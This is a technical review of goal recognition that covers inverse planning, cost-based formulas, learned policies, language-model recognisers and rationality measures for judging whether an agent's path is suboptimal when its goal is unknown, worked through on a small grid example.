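# Inferring suboptimal behaviour from trajectories when the agent's goal is unknown

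## What it means for a path to be suboptimal when the goal is hidden

Inferring suboptimal behaviour from a trajectory means judging whether an agent took a poor path without knowing its goal. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a circle on a screen. Psychologists face this problem when they study how people make sense of one another's actions, and computer scientists face it in goal recognition, the task of working out an agent's goal from what it does. The problem is difficult because effort is wasted only relative to a goal. For example, whether a long walk north is a good way to reach a shop depends on where the shop is.

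Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have had a single goal all along and be moving towards it erratically. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand unknown to the observer, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next thing. The same path includes wasted steps if she was moving erratically, but none if she went to post a letter. Baker and colleagues call the observer's problem ill-posed, meaning that the evidence fits many answers. To choose among them, the observer needs prior knowledge of what agents want and how they act.

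### States, costs and the example grid

A state describes the situation at one moment, including the agent's position. An action takes the agent from one state to the next and has a cost, a number that represents time, effort or anything else the agent wants to save. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states and actions that the observer sees. A goal is a state or set of conditions that the agent is trying to achieve, and an optimal path to a goal reaches it at the lowest total cost. A goal can have several optimal paths.

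This report uses one small example for every method discussed later. An agent moves north, south, east or west on an open grid, one square at a time, and each move costs 1. It cannot stand still. Positions are written as (squares east, squares north), and the agent starts at (0,0). The observer has a list of three candidate goals: A at (6,0), B at (0,6) and C at (2,6). The observer sees no walls. The example is similar to, but simpler than, the mazes that Baker and colleagues showed to people, which were 17 squares by 9 and had three marked goals, walls and diagonal moves.

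The observer watches one of two paths:

- Path 1 runs straight east to (3,0), in 3 steps.
- Path 2 runs east to (3,0), climbs to (3,2) and comes back down to (3,0), in 7 steps.

Both stop short of every candidate goal, so the observer cannot simply compare a finished path with the optimal one. The usual remedy is to complete the path as cheaply as possible. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes the construction: for each goal, take the actions so far and join on an optimal plan from the current state. The excess for a goal g is then

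excess(g) = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to g − cheapest cost from the start to g.

This way of counting is generous because it includes only the waste the agent has already committed and assumes there will be no more. It also assumes that every goal can still be reached, so, as *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* points out, it cannot account for irreversible failures. This is not a problem on the grid, where an agent can always walk back.

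| Goal | Cheapest cost from the start | Cost by way of Path 1 | Cost by way of Path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,0) | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| B (0,6) | 6 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| C (2,6) | 8 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 |

### Suboptimal for one goal, for every candidate, for every conceivable goal

A path is suboptimal for a goal when its excess for that goal is greater than zero. Path 1 has an excess of 6 steps for B, 2 for C and zero for A, so it is suboptimal for B and C but not for A. An observer who knows only that the agent wants one of the three cannot conclude that Path 1 is suboptimal for the agent's actual goal, because an efficient agent going to A could have taken it.

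Path 2, by contrast, has an excess of 4 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so it is suboptimal for every candidate goal. The observer can conclude this without deciding which goal is the true one. The idea is attractive because it seems to detect waste from behaviour alone. But the conclusion still depends on the list of candidates. If we add a fourth candidate, "go to (3,2), then to A", the shortest way to meet it takes 5 + 5 = 10 steps. Path 2 followed by three steps east also takes 10, so its excess for this goal is zero, even though the agent's movements haven't changed.

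If a goal can be anything at all, no path is suboptimal for every goal, because the agent might simply want to move in exactly that way. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, make this point with dance and ritual, in which the movements serve no purpose beyond themselves.

People do sometimes conclude that an agent's movements are themselves the goal, but sparingly. In the first of their three experiments, Schachner and Carey showed 128 adults an animated character who jumped and slid from side to side. Some viewers saw him do this in an empty space, while others saw the same movements sort coloured balls into matching boxes. Across the three experiments, participants concluded that the movements themselves were the goal only when the actions looked intentional and were not an efficient means to anything outside them. Schachner and Carey give a probabilistic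 reason for this. Movement goals as a class fit any behaviour, and there are so many of them that each one starts with a tiny probability. An ordinary goal that explains the path equally well should therefore be more probable. The path itself does not rule out "he wanted to walk that exact loop" as an explanation of Path 2, but the observer's sense of what agents are likely to want makes it a last resort.

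### What a verdict takes for granted

To judge whether a path is suboptimal, an observer has to assume costs as well as a goal, and the costs matter as much. Suppose the ground in the three western columns (0, 1 and 2) is steep, so that each step north there costs 2. The direct way to C now costs 14, while going east to column 3, north along it and one step back west costs 10. Path 1, which was suboptimal for C on flat ground, is now the start of an optimal path to C. An observer who doesn't know about the slope will still judge it suboptimal for C.

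No map of steep and flat ground can justify the four-step loop in Path 2 if the goal is a single square beyond the loop and every square has a fixed, positive cost. The loop brings the agent back to the square it left, so removing it gives a path to the same goal with a lower total cost. The loop can make sense only if something else differs between the agent's first and second visits to (3,0). The agent may have posted a letter, learned something, or waited for a gate to open. Whether it has returned to the same state therefore depends on what the observer counts as part of the state.

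The last two assumptions concern the agent's constraints and beliefs. A constraint is a state or action that the agent will not or cannot use, whatever its goal. A path that looks roundabout on an empty map may be the shortest one that respects the constraint. Beliefs matter because an agent plans according to what it believes about the world. In their experiments, Baker and colleagues assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. The table above also depends on this assumption.

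### The principle of efficient action

Observers mostly fill these gaps by presuming that agents take the most efficient way to their goals that circumstances allow. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely call interpreting behaviour this way the teleological stance. It relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the physical situation, without referring to the agent's mental states. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they write that a goal explains an action if and only if the action appears as "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" within the constraints of reality.

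People expect others to act efficiently from an early age. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, showed 20 infants an animation of a red ball with a face that jumped over a barrier to reach a blue cone. The barrier's height varied, and the ball adjusted its jump to match. Once the infants' looking time had fallen by half, they saw a much lower barrier. The ball cleared it with either a low jump, which the infants had never seen, or a needlessly high jump like those they had seen before. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, and they looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 seconds for the low jump.

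Liu and Spelke tested whether infants simply like high, fast jumps by showing another 20 infants the same movements with the barrier beyond the cone, where it obstructed nothing. They found no reliable difference in looking time (11.2 seconds for high jumps, 12.8 for low). A third group of 20 first watched the ball leap over nothing, then saw a barrier in its way for the first time. Like the first group, these infants looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2), although they had seen no earlier evidence that the ball moved efficiently.

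The samples are small, and the contrast between the first two groups is not strong (p = 0.042, or 0.081 without one influential infant). Liu and Spelke also allow that infants may track only the length or indirectness of a path and have no general notion of cost. The third group's result is still the most informative here, because it suggests that observers expect efficiency before they watch an agent and can keep expecting it after seeing an agent behave wastefully.

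Adults also expect efficient movement, and this expectation affects what they think they saw. Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, had 85 adults watch a hand reach for an object and vanish midway, then touch the screen where they had last seen the fingertip. When the hand arched over empty space, they touched about 9 pixels lower than when the same arch cleared an obstacle. When a straight reach was about to hit an obstacle, their touches shifted upwards by about 6 pixels. Both errors were towards the efficient movement.

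Goal recognition in computer science has a similar basis. According to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), cost-based methods, including Masters and Sardiña's, assume that agents are rational, so behaviour that matches a near-optimal plan for a goal counts as evidence of that goal.

Taken strictly, though, the principle leaves no room for mistakes. If a goal explains only the most efficient action towards it, then goal A cannot explain an inefficient path to A. Nothing on the list explains Path 2, so the observer must find another goal or another constraint, and cannot conclude that the agent was going to A and blundered on the way. Csibra and Gergely see a related problem when someone acts on a false belief or pretends, and they propose that children solve it by crediting the agent with a fictional world in which the action would make sense. This extension still assumes that the agent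 is rational, so it does not allow for error. To say that an agent has a goal and pursues it badly, the observer has to assume that agents usually, rather than always, act efficiently, and then needs some way to specify how often they do.

### Is the loop a mistake?

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes how an observer who knows two of the three elements (action, goal and constraints) can work out the third. Someone watching Path 2 knows the action and is unsure of both the others, and of the agent's beliefs and competence besides. Several explanations fit the seven steps:

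- Noise. The agent is heading for A and usually takes the best step, but sometimes takes another. Two stray moves north, each put right by a move south, produce the loop.
- An errand. The agent had something to do at (3,2) and then carried on, as the woman with the letter did.
- A planning error. The agent wants A but works out its route badly, for instance by looking only a few moves ahead. Unlike noise, a fault of this kind would tend to recur in the same circumstances.
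- A false belief. The agent thought that a wall two squares high stood just east of (3,0) and went north to get round it. At (3,2) it saw clear floor and came back. From there, returning to row 0 costs no more than carrying on east, since A is 5 steps away by either route.
- A constraint. A barrier runs the whole length of the grid east of column 3, with gates that open only after the seventh step. An agent that cannot stand still has to walk somewhere while it waits.
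- A social norm, meaning a rule of conduct that members of a group share. Everyone who goes east must first sign in at a desk at (3,2). Conspicuous inefficiency can even be the point of a shared practice: *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* sets out the hypothesis that copying an action with no evident practical use is a powerful signal of social bonds.

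The agent on the grid may also have changed its mind, as the woman did. At (3,2), C has the smallest excess of any candidate, 2 steps compared with 4 for A, so the agent could have switched from A to C and then back to A. Each leg would have been efficient for the goal the agent had at the time.

Whether anything has gone wrong by the first square of the return journey already depends on which account is true. The loop is a mistake if it came from noise or a planning error. If there was an errand, a locked gate or a desk to sign in at, the agent could not have reached A in fewer than 10 steps, so it wasted none. If the agent had a false belief about the grid, the answer depends on the standard used. Its path was four steps too long for the actual grid, but no longer than necessary for the grid it believed it was on.

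## Inverse planning: from an observed path to probable goals

Inverse planning starts with a model in which an agent's actions are likely, but not certain, to be efficient. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how an agent with that goal would probably move. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to convert the probability of the path given each goal into the probability of each goal given the path.

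### The calculation, step by step

The observer lists the candidate goals and gives each one a prior, meaning the probability it had before the agent moved. Then, for each goal g, the observer assigns a value to every action the agent could take from its current square. On the grid, this value is minus the cost of taking the action and continuing by the cheapest route:

value(a) = −(cost of a + cheapest cost from the next square to g)

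A softmax function turns the values into probabilities:

P(a | square, g) = exp(β × value(a)) / sum of exp(β × value(b)) over every available action b

Here β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly the agent favours cheaper actions. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives the probability of the whole path under g. The observer multiplies this by the prior and divides by the total for all the goals, so that the results sum to 1:

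P(g | path) = P(path | g) × P(g) / sum of P(path | h) × P(h) over every candidate h

The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after seeing the path. An observer can also update it after every step. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) predicts how an audience will interpret animated characters by keeping a list of hypotheses and revising their probabilities at each observed action.

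Path 1, the three steps east, shows how this works. Suppose the grid extends in every direction, so the agent always has four moves. A step away from a goal then adds 2 to the total cost, 1 for the step and 1 for undoing it. With β = 1, such a step has exp(−2), or about 0.135, times the probability of a step on a shortest route.

- If the goal is A, east is the only best move on all three squares. Each step has a probability of 1/(1 + 3 × 0.135) = 0.71, and the path has a probability of 0.36.
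- If the goal is C, north and east are equally good on the first two squares, so each of those steps has a probability of 0.44. On the third square, C is due north, and a step east has a probability of only 0.096. The product is 0.019.
- If the goal is B, every step east is a step away from it. The product is 0.0003.

With equal priors, the posterior is 0.95 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.05 for C. C is less probable than A partly because an agent going to C would have wasted the third step. That agent could also just as well have started north, so the first two steps east were less likely if the goal was C.

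### What beta does

At β = 0, all actions are equally likely, so the path carries no information about the goal and the posterior equals the prior. As β rises, the same path gives stronger evidence for some goals over others.

| β | Probability that an agent going to A first steps east | Posterior for A | Posterior for B | Posterior for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
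| 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.995 | under 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At infinity, the agent always takes an optimal action, choosing at random when several are equally good. A single step that is wasted under a given goal therefore rules that goal out. The loop in Path 2 would rule out all three goals, leaving the posterior undefined because Bayes' rule would divide by zero.

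Baker and colleagues describe the choice of β as a trade-off. A high value fits shortest paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low value fits most paths moderately well and none closely. They also point out that if the agent has one fixed goal, this model can explain a detour only with a low β. The model therefore treats detours caused by an errand, a false belief or a careless step all as noise, which is why some later models use planners that make structured mistakes.

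To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues had 16 participants watch 99 short animations of a moving dot. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The model version that best matched their ratings had a β of 2.0, although it also allowed the agent to change its goal.

One comparison shows that people consider the routes an agent did not take. In some mazes the wall between the dot and its goals was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants gave a lower rating to the goal it could have reached faster through the gap. The same movements around a solid wall did not lower that goal's rating, because the dot had no alternative.

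### Two shortcuts from goal recognition

The softmax calculation needs a value for every action at every step. Goal recognition researchers often work with problems with far more states than a small grid, so they have looked for formulas that use only a few path costs, which a standard planning program can compute.

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observed actions. This works like an infinite β. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. For each goal they compute two costs: c(g, O), the cheapest way to reach g that includes the observed actions O, and c(g, not O), the cheapest way that does not. The cost difference is

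Δ = c(g, O) − c(g, not O)

They assume that the probability of complying with O falls exponentially with c(g, O), and that the probability of not complying falls in the same way with c(g, not O). Since the agent must do one or the other, the two probabilities sum to 1, which gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Multiplying by the priors and normalising gives the posterior. The method takes two runs of a planner for each goal.

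Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the formula is an approximation. Strictly, the observer should add up the probabilities of all the plans that fit the observations, but the formula counts only the best one. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits what the observer saw. The formula gives the observation a probability of 0.5, when it should be 0.25. The error is larger in the grid, where only one of the 28 shortest routes to C begins with two steps east, yet the formula gives those two steps a probability of 0.5 if the agent is going to C.

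Many applications simplify the cost difference by subtracting the ordinary optimal cost instead of c(g, not O), which makes it the same as the excess in the first section. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) reports that this substitution works in all but one corner case. For Path 1, the simplified difference is 0 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. With β = 1, the sigmoid gives 0.5, 0.0025 and 0.119, which normalise to 0.80, 0.004 and 0.19.

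The substitution changes the figures for A but not the order of the three goals. The straight line east is the only shortest route to A, so an agent that avoided the observed moves would need 8 steps. The original cost difference is therefore −2, and the posterior for A is 0.88.

Mor Vered and Gal Kaminka use a ratio instead, in work on movement through continuous space. As Masters and Sardina set it out, the score for a goal is

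optimal cost / cheapest cost by way of the observations

and the scores are then normalised. Vered and Kaminka do not derive the ratio from Bayes' rule. They chose it because it did best of three candidate scores in a comparison with human performance. For Path 1 the scores are 6/6 = 1 for A, 6/12 = 0.5 for B and 8/10 = 0.8 for C.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax at each step, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
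| Sigmoid of the simplified cost difference, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Ratio of optimal cost to cost through the path | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

All three methods rank A first, C second and B last, but an observer who needs to act on the result would treat 0.95 and 0.43 very differently. The ratio has no β to adjust, and it measures waste relative to the length of the journey. If C were 80 steps away instead of 8, its ratio with two wasted steps would be 80/82, or 0.98, while its sigmoid score would not change. Both formulas work poorly on some wasteful paths.

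Ramírez and Geffner tested the sigmoid on six planning problems. In one, a robot stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the true word was always among the top-ranked goals, but an average of 6 words tied for first place after 10% of the actions, and 1.13 after the whole plan. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found gave less accurate cost estimates and therefore worse rankings. It ranked the true word first in none of the cases after 10% of the actions and in 73% after the whole plan.

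Only two of the six problems used suboptimal plans. In those two, the true goal was among the optimal planner's top-ranked goals at least 88% of the time, but the observer had only two or three goals to choose from.

### Learning how the agent usually behaves

Some recent methods replace the optimal planner with a model of behaviour learned from examples. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of a person who has two equally short routes to the grocery and always takes the one through a park to the north. The other route starts east, as does the route to the person's workplace. If the person sets off east, a method based on path length treats the two destinations as equally likely, but anyone who knows the person's habits would guess the workplace.

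GRAIL trains a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, for each candidate goal. It learns each policy from recorded, possibly inefficient paths of agents pursuing that goal. Given a new path, GRAIL compares the agent's actions with those each policy would have produced and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions directly. GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings, and AIRL also learns a reward function.

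They tested these versions in MiniGrid, a 9-by-9 grid with up to six goals, and in PandaReach, a simulated robot arm with up to four. They compared them with GRAQL and DRACO, which learn a policy or action values for each goal by trial and error, with a reward for reaching that goal. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

The clearest result came from a MiniGrid version of the grocery example. There were two possible goals, and the agent always took the same one of several shortest routes to each. After seeing 20 to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1.0, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. The experiment favours GRAIL, because the two habitual routes began in different directions and the test paths followed the same habits as the training paths. It still shows how much an observer can gain from knowing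 a habit that doesn't lengthen the path.

Elhadad and colleagues made MiniGrid paths suboptimal by inserting needless turns before each move. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, behavioural cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL 0.57. With two goals and 10% visible, GRAQL scored 0.83, behavioural cloning 0.80, GAIL 0.57 and AIRL 0.53. In the longer version of the paper, they put the gain on suboptimal paths at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which fits the harder tasks, with four or six goals, better than the easy ones. Scores also varied widely between the ten tasks in each condition, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for GRAQL's 0.83.

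On optimal MiniGrid paths, GRAQL beat every version of GRAIL when there were two or four goals, and GAIL did best when there were six. On the robot arm, with only 2% of each path visible, behavioural cloning did better than DRACO at every noise level, and the largest improvement over DRACO was about 0.4.

GRAIL's strength has a drawback for judging suboptimality, because a policy trained on wasteful paths scores the usual waste as normal. If everyone who went to A in the training data made the loop in Path 2, the loop would be good evidence for A, and a direct walk would look odd. The score measures distance from habit, so an observer still has to compare the habit with the most efficient route to know whether it is wasteful. GRAIL also needs a closed list of goals, and its scores are not calibrated probabilities.

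### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can infer goals without a planner or a set of recorded paths, because it can draw on what its training text contained about how people and machines get things done. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models without giving them worked examples. Each prompt contained a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. The model had to score every goal, with the scores summing to 1, and then explain its answer.

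The four domains were block stacking, a small campus scenario, deliveries by truck and robots moving containers in a dock. Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that the agent has already completed. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for the top score. Precision also falls when a method names several goals at once.

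| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with 50% | Accuracy with 100% | Precision with 10% | Precision with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

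With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS, a small open model, looks better than the landmark method, but mainly because it named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method named 1.3. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS closely matched the landmark method and reached 98.9% accuracy in block stacking. GPT-4o hardly improved between 10% and 100%, behaving like a Bayesian observer who keeps the prior and ignores the path. Qwen often returned no usable answer.

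The models' explanations often did not match their scores. GPT-4o, for example, would name a block as important but score the goals as if it did not matter. The prompt had the models give their scores before writing out any reasoning in the answer, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the reverse order would help. The prompt also did not mention that some actions might be missing. Qwen sometimes declared an incomplete sequence impossible and refused to choose a goal, so some of its failures may reflect the instructions as well as its ability to recognise goals.

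These tests measure how well a language model identifies a goal and do not show whether it can spot a wasteful path. The prompt would also make a wasteful path hard to report, because the model's scores for the goals must sum to 1, so it cannot answer that none of them fits.

### When every goal fits badly

The same restriction applies to every posterior over a fixed list of goals. For Path 2, with the step-by-step softmax and β = 1, the posterior is 0.97 for A, 0.03 for C and less than 0.001 for B. If one of these is the agent's only goal, it has wasted four steps, yet the observer is slightly more confident in A than after Path 1. The loop adds four steps to the journey whichever goal the agent has, so it does little to change the goals' ranking. Normalising then removes what the goals have in common, including the path's low probability under all of them.

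In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid takes a path that does not fit an optimal plan for any of six goals. Their 2009 method rules out all six, so an observer can tell that the path was inefficient for every candidate, though not whether the agent took one stray step or twenty. Their later probabilistic method ranks the goals and ends up favouring the one the agent reaches. This is an improvement if one only wants to know the goal, but the ranking does not show that the path was inefficient.

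The total probability of the path before normalising gives some information about fit. It falls from 0.13 for Path 1 to 0.0001 for Path 2. But longer paths have lower totals even when the agent moves well, because each uncertain step multiplies the total by a number below 1. The observer therefore needs something to compare the total with.

Chandra and colleagues provide one such comparison. Their animation software could generate characters that moved senselessly, but the original model assumed rational agents and so had no hypothesis for this. They added the hypothesis that a character is irrational and picks its actions at random. On the grid, we can add a random walker as a fourth candidate with the same prior as the three goals. With β = 1, its posterior rises from 0.04 after Path 1 to 0.13 after Path 2, so the observer still thinks that the agent is probably going to A. With β = 2,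 it rises from 0.02 to 0.66, and the observer concludes that the agent is probably wandering. The same seven steps lead to different conclusions because a higher β assumes that a purposeful agent avoids waste more reliably.

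## Measuring wasted effort across all candidate goals

Normalising hides any waste that the candidate goals have in common, so an observer has to measure that waste separately to detect it. Masters and Sardiña proposed a way to do this in 2019 and published a journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, in 2021. They use "rational" narrowly, to mean sensitive to cost. An optimal plan is fully rational, and a plan with a higher cost for the same goal is less so. An agent can therefore count as irrational because it is drunk, wants to mislead someone, or faces costs that the observer did not expect.

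### Wasteful whichever goal is the true one

Masters and Sardina give the example of a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. If the cook peels potatoes and fills a pan with water, these steps are efficient for boiled potatoes and increasingly wasteful for the other two dishes. The observer can't conclude anything from this, because getting closer to one goal often means moving away from the others. Heating the oven, however, helps with none of the three dishes, so it is wasteful whichever one the cook wants. The cook could also get out a frying pan, peel potatoes and open a can of soup. Each step helps with one dish, but the sequence is wasteful for all three.

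To make this precise, they compare two paths. As before, c(g, O) is the cheapest cost of reaching goal g by way of the observed path O. A path O′ is strictly less rational than O if

c(g, O′) > c(g, O) for every candidate goal g

On the grid, every goal takes more steps to reach via Path 2 than via Path 1, so Path 2 is strictly less rational. Many pairs of paths can't be ranked this way. For example, if the agent walks three steps north from the start, reaching A, B and C takes 12, 6 and 8 steps, compared with 6, 12 and 10 via Path 1. The northern path is worse than Path 1 for A but better for B and C, so neither path is strictly less rational.

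The definition also covers paths that are suboptimal for every candidate goal. Before the agent moves, the cost of reaching each goal is the optimal cost, so a path is suboptimal for every candidate exactly when it is strictly less rational than not having moved.

A path is uniformly less rational than another if it is strictly less rational and the extra effort is the same for every goal. Path 2 is uniformly less rational than Path 1 because it adds 4 steps for A, B and C alike. When two paths end in the same place, the longer one is always uniformly less rational. A path can also be uniformly less rational than one that ends somewhere else, for example when the agent zigzags forward without favouring any goal.

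### What a pointless loop does to the standard formulas

The loop in Path 2 raises the simplified cost differences for A, B and C from 0, 6 and 2 to 4, 10 and 6. With β = 1, the sigmoid formula then raises the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.88, even though the path now fits every goal, including A, worse than before.

The 1 in the formula's denominator causes this. If we write a for exp(β × Δ), the sigmoid score is 1/(1 + a). Without the 1, it would be a plain exponential, 1/a = exp(−β × Δ). Adding the 1 lowers the score, and the effect shrinks as a grows. After Path 1, a equals 1 for A, so the extra 1 halves A's score. It reduces C's score by 12% and B's by less than 1%. The loop then multiplies every a by exp(4), or about 55, after which the extra 1 hardly affects any of the scores. A therefore recovers the share it had lost, even though the agent has done nothing to support it.

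Masters and Sardina state this as a theorem. If one goal is the most probable after a path, the sigmoid gives it an even higher probability after a uniformly less rational path. However, their proof assumes that the cost difference rises with the cost of the observed path, and ignores changes in the cost of avoiding the observed moves. This assumption holds for the simplified cost difference but not always for Ramírez and Geffner's original one. An agent going to A needs 8 steps to avoid the moves in Path 1 but only 6 to avoid those in Path 2, because the direct route to A already leaves out the loop. With the original cost difference, the probability of A therefore falls from 0.879 to 0.877.

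Replacing the sigmoid with the plain exponential removes the anomaly. The probability of A is then 0.88 after both paths, because the steps already taken add the same amount to every goal's cost difference and normalising cancels that amount. The result depends only on the distance to each goal now, compared with the distance at the start. An earlier paper, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), showed that the start and the current location are enough to rank the goals in this way. The exponential therefore prevents a pointless loop from increasing the observer's confidence only by ignoring the loop.

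Vered and Kaminka's ratio, optimal cost divided by cost through the path, has a different problem. A second theorem shows that if one goal has a higher optimal cost from the start than another, enough uniform waste will make the higher-cost goal more probable, because the ratio falls more slowly for a longer journey. After Path 2, the ratios are 0.60 for A and 0.57 for C. If the agent repeats the loop, they become 6/14, or 0.43, for A and 8/18, or 0.44, for C. C now has the higher ratio, although the agent is 3 steps from A and 7 from C.

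Some methods have the opposite bias. Masters and Sardina report that Shirin Sohrabi and colleagues' method, which allows for noisy and missing observations, penalises the most distant goal when a path becomes wasteful. The optimal route to a distant goal contains more steps the observer has not seen, and the method penalises the goal for each one.

### The rationality measure

Although the ratio can be misleading once normalised, the unnormalised values are useful because they all fall when a path is wasteful for every goal. Masters and Sardina therefore take the highest of them as their rationality measure:

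RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals g, of c(g) / c(g, O)

Here c(g) is the optimal cost of reaching g from the start. The rationality measure is 1 if the path is optimal for at least one candidate goal and less than 1 otherwise. Path 1 is optimal for A, so its measure is 1. Path 2 has ratios of 0.6, 0.375 and 0.57, so its measure is the largest of these, 0.6.

Taking the highest ratio gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, so a value of 1 doesn't show that the agent is acting efficiently. An agent going to B wastes 6 steps if it takes Path 1, but its rationality measure is still 1 because an agent going to A would have wasted none.

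A strictly less rational path always has a lower measure, but the converse does not hold. For example, Path 2 scores 0.6 and the three steps north score 1, yet an agent going to A would waste less effort by taking Path 2. The measure may also come from a goal that is not the most probable one. After two loops, the measure is 0.44, which comes from C, but A is still more probable because its cost difference is 8 and C's is 10.

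Masters and Sardina suggest that an observer could use an agent's score from one occasion to predict how wasteful the agent will be on the next. If the score is very low, a human could watch the agent more closely.

### Lowering confidence when effort is wasted

Their main use for the measure is to set β, the rationality parameter. In Ramírez and Geffner's method, whoever builds the system chooses β, and the usual value is 1. Masters and Sardina calculate it from the path instead:

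P(g | O) is proportional to exp(−β × Δ), with β = RM^γ

The formula uses the plain exponential, and the observer can multiply each score by a prior before normalising. The positive constant γ (gamma) controls how quickly confidence falls as the agent wastes more effort. If the path is optimal for some candidate goal, β equals 1 for any γ. Masters and Sardina call the formula self-modulating because β changes without manual adjustment. The formula needs one more planning calculation per goal than Ramírez and Geffner's method, to find the optimal cost from the start. The observer can calculate that cost in advance because it does not depend on the observations.

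For Path 2, with γ = 2, β is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The scores are:

- A: exp(−0.36 × 4) = 0.237
- B: exp(−0.36 × 10) = 0.027
- C: exp(−0.36 × 6) = 0.115

They normalise to 0.62, 0.07 and 0.30. The goals rank in the same order as before, but the observer is less sure of A.

| Formula | Probability of A after Path 1 | Probability of A after Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Plain exponential, β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
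| Normalised ratio | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Self-modulating, γ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Self-modulating, γ = 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Self-modulating, γ = 5 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The result after Path 2 depends heavily on γ. Masters and Sardina use γ = 2 in their examples but do not give a rule for choosing it.

The comparison of the formulas uses an 11-by-11 grid with three goals, where a diagonal move costs √2 and any other move costs 1. In one test, the agent heads efficiently towards the first goal until it reaches a certain square, then repeatedly loops back to that square. The table gives the probability of the first goal on successive visits to the square. The last row is for ten repetitions.

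| Visit | Sigmoid, β = 1 | Sigmoid, β = 0.1 | Normalised ratio | Self-modulating, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.969 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.984 |
| Second | 0.984 | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.575 |
| Third | 0.984 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.430 |
| Tenth | 0.984 | 0.482 | 0.393 | 0.338 |

With the sigmoid, the agent's loops make its goal look more certain. With the self-modulating formula, the probability falls almost to one third, the value it would have if the observer had no idea which goal was true. The ratio also falls, but it starts below 0.5 even though the agent has been moving efficiently, so a system that waits for one goal to pass a threshold before acting might never act.

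In another test, the agent sets off towards the first goal and then follows an increasingly roundabout zigzag. Each cell of the next table gives the leading goal and its probability, except in the last column, which gives the rationality measure. This measure is the square root of the published β because γ is 2.

| Point on the path | Sigmoid, β = 1 | Normalised ratio | Self-modulating, γ = 2 | Rationality measure |
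|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | Goal 1, 0.97 | Goal 1, 0.45 | Goal 1, 0.98 | 1 |
| w | Goal 3, 0.98 | Goal 3, 0.36 | Goal 3, 0.63 | 0.48 |
| x | Goal 2, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.37 | Goal 2, 0.39 | 0.41 |
| y | Goal 1, 0.995 | Goal 1, 0.42 | Goal 1, 0.60 | 0.39 |
| z | Goal 3, 0.61 | Goal 1, 0.36 | Goal 3, 0.36 | 0.27 |

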